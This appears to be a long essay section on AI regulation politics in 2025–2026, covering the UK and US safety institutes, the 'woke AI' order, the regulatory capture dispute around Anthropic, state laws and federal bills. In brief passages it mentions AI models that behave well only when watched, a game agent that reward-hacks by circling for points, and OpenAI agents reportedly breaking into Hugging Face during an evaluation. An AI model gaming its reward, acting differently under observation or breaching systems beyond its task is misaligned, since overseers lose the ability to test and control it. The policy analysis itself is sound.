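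Kyle's new remit still covered some questions about what AI may produce. One task of the criminal misuse team was to find ways to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Andreessen had accepted in 2023 that nearly every society bans such material, and Vance had said in Paris that stopping a predator is quite different from keeping an opinion from an adult. All three men separated crime from opinion. Christiano had drawn a different distinction, and a government can respect one while ignoring the other.

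In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, cautiously welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defense. She warned that officials might approve models after superficial checks "under the banner of security", and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Britain's press release gave her some reason for concern, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A government that hopes to use a company's product may find it awkward if its own institute reports that the product is dangerous, and this could lead to capture even without licensing.

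### The American institute becomes CAISI

Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported in February that the administration was targeting the American AI Safety Institute in mass firings of probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's staff. None of its employees had been invited to the Paris summit.

In March the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute, changed its instructions to outside scientists who worked with it. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* linked the change to the administration's campaign against "engineered social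 agendas" in AI. The removal of safety along with fairness suggests that officials did not accept the researchers' distinction.

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example of censorship, and the announcement kept national security at the center of the institute's work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and other covert behavior in AI from adversary countries.

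Lutnick's list did not mention the risk that an American system might escape human control. CAISI could still have studied that risk, but the word "demonstrable" made this harder. If a model behaves well only when someone is watching, testers may be unable to demonstrate any risk until the model is in use.

When Britain renamed its AI institute, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, said that "the work needs to go on" whatever the institute was called (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). He later welcomed CAISI as continuing the "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) disagreed, arguing that the government had turned from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition.

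The announcement partly supports both of them. CAISI kept several of the tests that safety researchers wanted most. But Lutnick also told it to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gives it a reason not to find serious faults in American models.

### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order on what AI models say. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

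- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

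The order complains about real products. It describes one model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures, and another that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It also uses the language of catastrophe, calling DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI".

The order is narrower than Trump's remark suggests. It applies to federal purchases and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to everyone else. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. The order did not create or cancel any tests for dangerous capabilities.

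The order still let officials use the government's buying power to influence what AI systems say. The ideas it objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, all belong to one side of American politics. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the vendor has to pay for the model's removal. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public might find it simplest to change the model for everyone.

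This supports Andreessen's slippery slope argument, though the new demand came from an administration that had adopted his complaint. It also bears out Christiano's concession that alignment would help whoever controlled a model, since a company could comply by telling its raters to mark down answers that favor DEI.

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War raised a related fear about who controls AI. a16z, Andreessen's firm, promoted a podcast conversation with Ben Thompson, the founder of Stratechery, about the dispute, which it described as revealing a "broader collision between AI power and state power". The concern in the June 2023 essay was that officials would press companies to add restrictions, but a government can also press a company to remove them, and one powerful enough to do that may also be able to influence what a chatbot says about politics.

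### Did governments accept the distinction?

Britain's actions suggest that its government did accept the difference between catastrophic risk and speech. Kyle kept the security work in the institute, moved the work on bias elsewhere and explained why. But he announced the change three days after Vance's speech, so he may also have wanted to please Washington.

The American evidence fits better with another explanation, that the word "safety" had become so unpopular that the work could survive only under a different name. In May 2026 NIST removed the word from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations, and turned the group toward innovation and adoption. FedScoop reported that the consortium's six new task groups included one on chemical and biological security and another on the "bias and limitations of generative tools". If NIST had been applying Christiano's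 distinction, it would probably have dropped the second subject, but it kept both.

Security breaches then gave the administration a reason unrelated to speech for testing models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face in July. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities within weeks of such breaches.

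Outsiders could not judge how good the tests were. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still had not published its testing framework. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

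This secrecy should worry investors as much as safety researchers, because startups can't tell whether the tests favor their competitors, and the public doesn't know whether officials have started testing for opinions as well as hacking.

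## 2025 and 2026: the capture charge when safety-minded companies are rich

In October 2025 a White House official accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, a charge Andreessen had made only against unnamed chief executives. The official was responding to a speech by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

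Clark explained his fear with the example of an AI steering a boat in a video game, which he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The AI learned to go in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought language models had the same fault, and said they were beginning to write some of the code for their successors. He was optimistic that researchers could align such systems, but also "deeply afraid".

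He wanted AI companies to listen to labor groups, religious leaders and the public, and he wanted the public to demand information from the companies. He did not ask for licensing. He told people anxious about misaligned systems, "Force us to publish details on this." But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that companies should already be disclosing information when such a crisis came. An investor could reasonably take that to mean that disclosure was only a first step.

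### Sacks's accusation and the replies

David Sacks, the venture capitalist in charge of AI policy at the White House, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

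The worry about startups came from Andreessen's June 2023 essay, and Ng had accused companies of spreading fear for gain that October. But Andreessen had treated the sincere believers (the "Baptists") and those who profit (the "bootleggers") as different people, whereas Anthropic's founders say they fear the technology they sell. Sacks also called this a strategy, so his charge depends on what the company intended and is easier to rebut than Andreessen's, which did not depend on intent.

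The rules in dispute had changed too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, and describes an emerging consensus on a milder approach, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Sacks was using an argument about barriers to entry against laws that mostly require companies to publish documents.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Claiming that agreement may have been politically useful, but it does not rebut the capture charge, since a company can agree with a government and still want to capture its regulators.

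Amodei (2025) gave a fuller reply on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Safety researchers had made the same argument in 2023 when they proposed high compute thresholds. This is a better answer than Hinton's appeal to his own sincerity, because anyone can check it against the law.

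He also made a new argument, writing that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of startups, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". That is true of startups that build applications on Claude, Anthropic's model, but not of those that train competing models, the kind a bootlegger would want to keep out.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would have preferred a uniform federal standard to "a patchwork of state laws", the phrase OpenAI had used against SB 1047 in 2024. He had supported California's law because Congress was too slow. In his account, Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's main budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so opposing it is weak evidence of a capture strategy.

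He also answered a version of the censorship charge, which 404 Media covered under the headline *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. To show that Anthropic's models were not unusually biased, he cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that had found the company's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models. He added that no model is perfectly balanced, because "developers are never fully in control of their outputs". Alignment researchers would recognize this problem, since a company can't guarantee its model's politics for much the same reason that it can't guarantee the model won't fake a test.

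Some investors sided with Anthropic. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a venture capitalist and LinkedIn co-founder, defended the company against Sacks.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Wiener's second attempt at a law on catastrophic risk, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP but has no duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no annual audit. Developers that cross the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year have to:

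- publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days

The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.

Amodei slightly overstated the exemption. A developer that crosses the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents. It is exempt from the safety framework requirement and the fines.

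New York's RAISE Act, written by State Assembly member Alex Bores, at first used a different cut-off. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

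These laws do not burden small companies the way the capture charge predicts. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend at most 0.4 percent of its revenue on it, and a typical startup would spend nothing. Startups also feared that SB 1047 would harm them indirectly, because Meta might stop releasing free models. These laws avoid that harm because a developer that publishes and follows its safety framework can still release a model's weights.

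Under the revenue threshold, though, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could train a very dangerous model and still avoid the main duties. SB 1047 would have covered that laboratory because it based its threshold on what a developer spent.

The investors' case is stronger when it is about competition among large companies. Anthropic already had a published safety policy when California made such policies compulsory, so the law required less new work from it than from any large rival without one. A former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed in 2024 had suspected that large companies would want this kind of advantage. But the competitors that had to catch up were also very large.

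The officials who apply a law can still be captured after it passes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined how California was putting SB 53 into practice and argued that the state's choices would matter across the United States and abroad. One of Ziosi's dozen co-authors was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Newsom had recruited as an expert adviser on AI for California when he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic has announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer.

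The appointment does not show that his earlier advice favored the company. But *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended in 2023 that former regulators wait before working for the companies they had supervised. Such a rule could easily miss someone who had only advised a government.

### The political funds

While Sacks and Anthropic argued over motives, both camps were raising money for the 2026 elections. Scott Alexander's blog post *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* appeared on Astral Codex Ten in October 2025, the day Bores announced he was running for Congress. The title refers to a puzzle Alexander wrote about in 2019. Americans spent $12 billion on almonds in 2018 and $5 billion on that year's elections, and he could not see why industries with so much at stake spent so little on politics.

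Alexander thought Andreessen had learned what spending more on politics could achieve. In 2024 Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, raised $260 million, about three times as much as the pro-Israel group AIPAC. A super PAC may spend without limit on advertisements but may not give money to candidates. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Fairshake at least $40 million. It spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a critic of cryptocurrency who was running for the Senate in California. The advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff and did not mention cryptocurrency. She came third. Alexander admitted that she might have lost anyway, but other politicians learned that opposing cryptocurrency could bring similar attacks.

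The AI industry's version is called Leading the Future. Alexander put its starting fund at $200 million, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. He expected it to copy Fairshake and "destroy any candidate who dares support regulations on AI" by running advertisements about other subjects.

Alexander also urged readers to give to Bores, and calculated that if a thousand effective altruists each gave candidates the legal maximum of about $7,000, they would raise $7 million. Candidates value such donations more than a super PAC's advertisements because they can spend the money themselves. He thought safety advocates had been too quiet about politics, partly because their earlier efforts had relied on people from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

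Anthropic joined in with much larger sums, announcing a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation. In April it announced its own fund, AnthroPAC, whose donors face strict contribution limits. A reader commenting at Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that Brockman and his wife had pledged 10,000 times as much to Leading the Future as any Anthropic employee could give to AnthroPAC. The comparison leaves out the company's $20 million gift, but Anthropic was still outspent.

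By September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a small group of donors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on election spending, calls them all "Big AI" and objects to their influence whichever policies they prefer. That criticism is harder for Anthropic to answer than Sacks's, because it doesn't depend on the company lying about the danger.

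The super PACs' spending had mixed results. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reported for The Intercept that they changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the figures. The networks of Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost in June. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash.

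Alexander was largely right about the style of the advertisements. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the group Bellingcat. Two of the advertisements gave voters no information about AI policy. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and the other called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

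He was less right about how powerful the money was. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it is Leading the Future's main opponent and could be expected to say so.

These alliances are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's original account. In 2023 he warned that leading AI companies wanted a government-protected cartel. Two years later, his firm and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were the largest donors to a fund that opposed pro-regulation candidates. Perhaps Brockman wanted a federal law in place of state laws, as OpenAI had in 2024. But anyone who says that rules serve incumbents has to explain why he spent so much to defeat the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act.

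Andreessen's own part in the argument in 2026 was mostly financial, apart from the 2023 conversation that his firm re-released in January.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, members of Congress released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, as California did. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

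Safety advocates disliked the draft's provision blocking state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it, though he praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

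The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said it focused on only a "handful of companies". The Alliance for a Better Future and Fathom endorsed it in statements carried by Capitol Releases, and Fathom's chief executive wanted a competitive market of independent verifiers. OpenAI also supported it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

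An investor could fairly say that this confirms a prediction, since OpenAI had fought California's bill in 2024 and now supported a national one that would override state laws. But the FRONTIER Act put its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so it is a poor example of a law that protects them from startups.

Anthropic wanted something weaker. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that AI companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment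 did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explained how hard it would have been to stop a dangerous model under Anthropic's draft bill. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

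Under the draft, evaluators would have certified themselves, with no official standard to meet. Bullock predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic was also asking Congress to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the best-known state AI laws, a year after Sacks blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them openly since June. Hashim, who edits Transformer, found some of the proposals better than the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on company security and on AI that does AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the backlash. Its head of federal affairs admitted that the language on state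 laws was "not precise enough".

Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War gave it some reason for this fear. But a law that lets companies choose lenient auditors and makes dangerous models hard to stop would serve incumbents at the public's expense, which is a kind of regulatory capture that Andreessen left out of his essay.

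### The stock market listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026. A year earlier, its head of national security had told a Senate committee that Anthropic was the world's fourth-most valuable private company (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

The listing greatly strengthens the motive that investors alleged. If the stock market valued Anthropic at $1 trillion, a rule that raised its value by 1 percent would be worth $10 billion to its shareholders, 500 times what the company gave Public First Action in February. Anthropic must now also answer to public shareholders, many of whom will care more about profit than about its founders' worries.

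It also weakens an old defense of safety researchers. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer Janus vouched that people working on existential risk could earn much more elsewhere. A researcher who holds Anthropic shares may now be very rich, and will get richer if the company does well. If employees give some of that wealth to safety nonprofits, as effective altruists often do, the charge that researchers are paid to worry could extend to people who have never worked for an AI company.

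However, a large financial interest does not by itself give a company reason to favor strict rules. An order blocking Anthropic's next model would cut its revenue immediately, while a law that kept out startups might take years to pay off and would not stop its main competitors, which are large companies. The October draft, which Anthropic wrote a month before the listing, would have made the company harder to regulate, so if money influenced the draft, it did not push toward stricter rules.

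Researchers and advocates outside the companies have mostly answered by keeping their distance. Bengio advised in Transformer that October, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and other groups had written to the Senate to ask that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and no cancellation of stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft bill did not meet the first or last of these demands, and the groups publicly attacked it. Their opposition counts against the charge that they were Baptists to Anthropic's bootlegger, giving moral cover to a bill the company wanted.

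That answers the claim that safety advocates follow the industry's money. It is a weaker answer to Andreessen's prediction that companies will get the rules they want whatever the advocates say. Anthropic promised to revise its draft because of the backlash, but Congress had not passed any frontier AI law by early December.

### Three bills in Congress

By then the serious proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

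| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
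| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of what the safety groups had asked for in September, because it has no binding standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and complained that AI companies "write their own rules". Maloy wanted "an outside set of eyes" to check their work. Hashim and colleagues thought the SAFE AI Act was the strongest of the three, but regretted that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

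OpenAI supported the original FRONTIER Act, which, unlike the revised bill, would have overridden state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, had not formally joined the new version. Anthropic's October draft conflicted with all three bills over state laws, and its court procedure protected developers far more than the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers did. Andreessen Horowitz had funded Leading the Future, which Alexander believed was meant to crush politicians who tried to regulate AI.

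Of the three, the MONITOR Act comes closest to what Andreessen warned about in 2023, because it would require a license. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. He had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he also wrote, "I’m glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation". Vance, by contrast, had told the Paris summit to be suspicious when incumbents asked for regulation.

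The SAFE AI Act has less obvious risks of capture. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see its problems as the company does. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, which could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead at the time, unless smaller competitors had room to catch up. Its liability rules would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and Anthropic could bear that expense more easily than a startup could.

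In December 2026, the alternative to a law from Congress was supervision of releases by the Trump administration, which had taken up the capture charge. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing, and that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An investor who fears favoritism should find supervision without a statute more worrying than a license, because a startup refused a license could at least challenge the decision in court using the text of the law.
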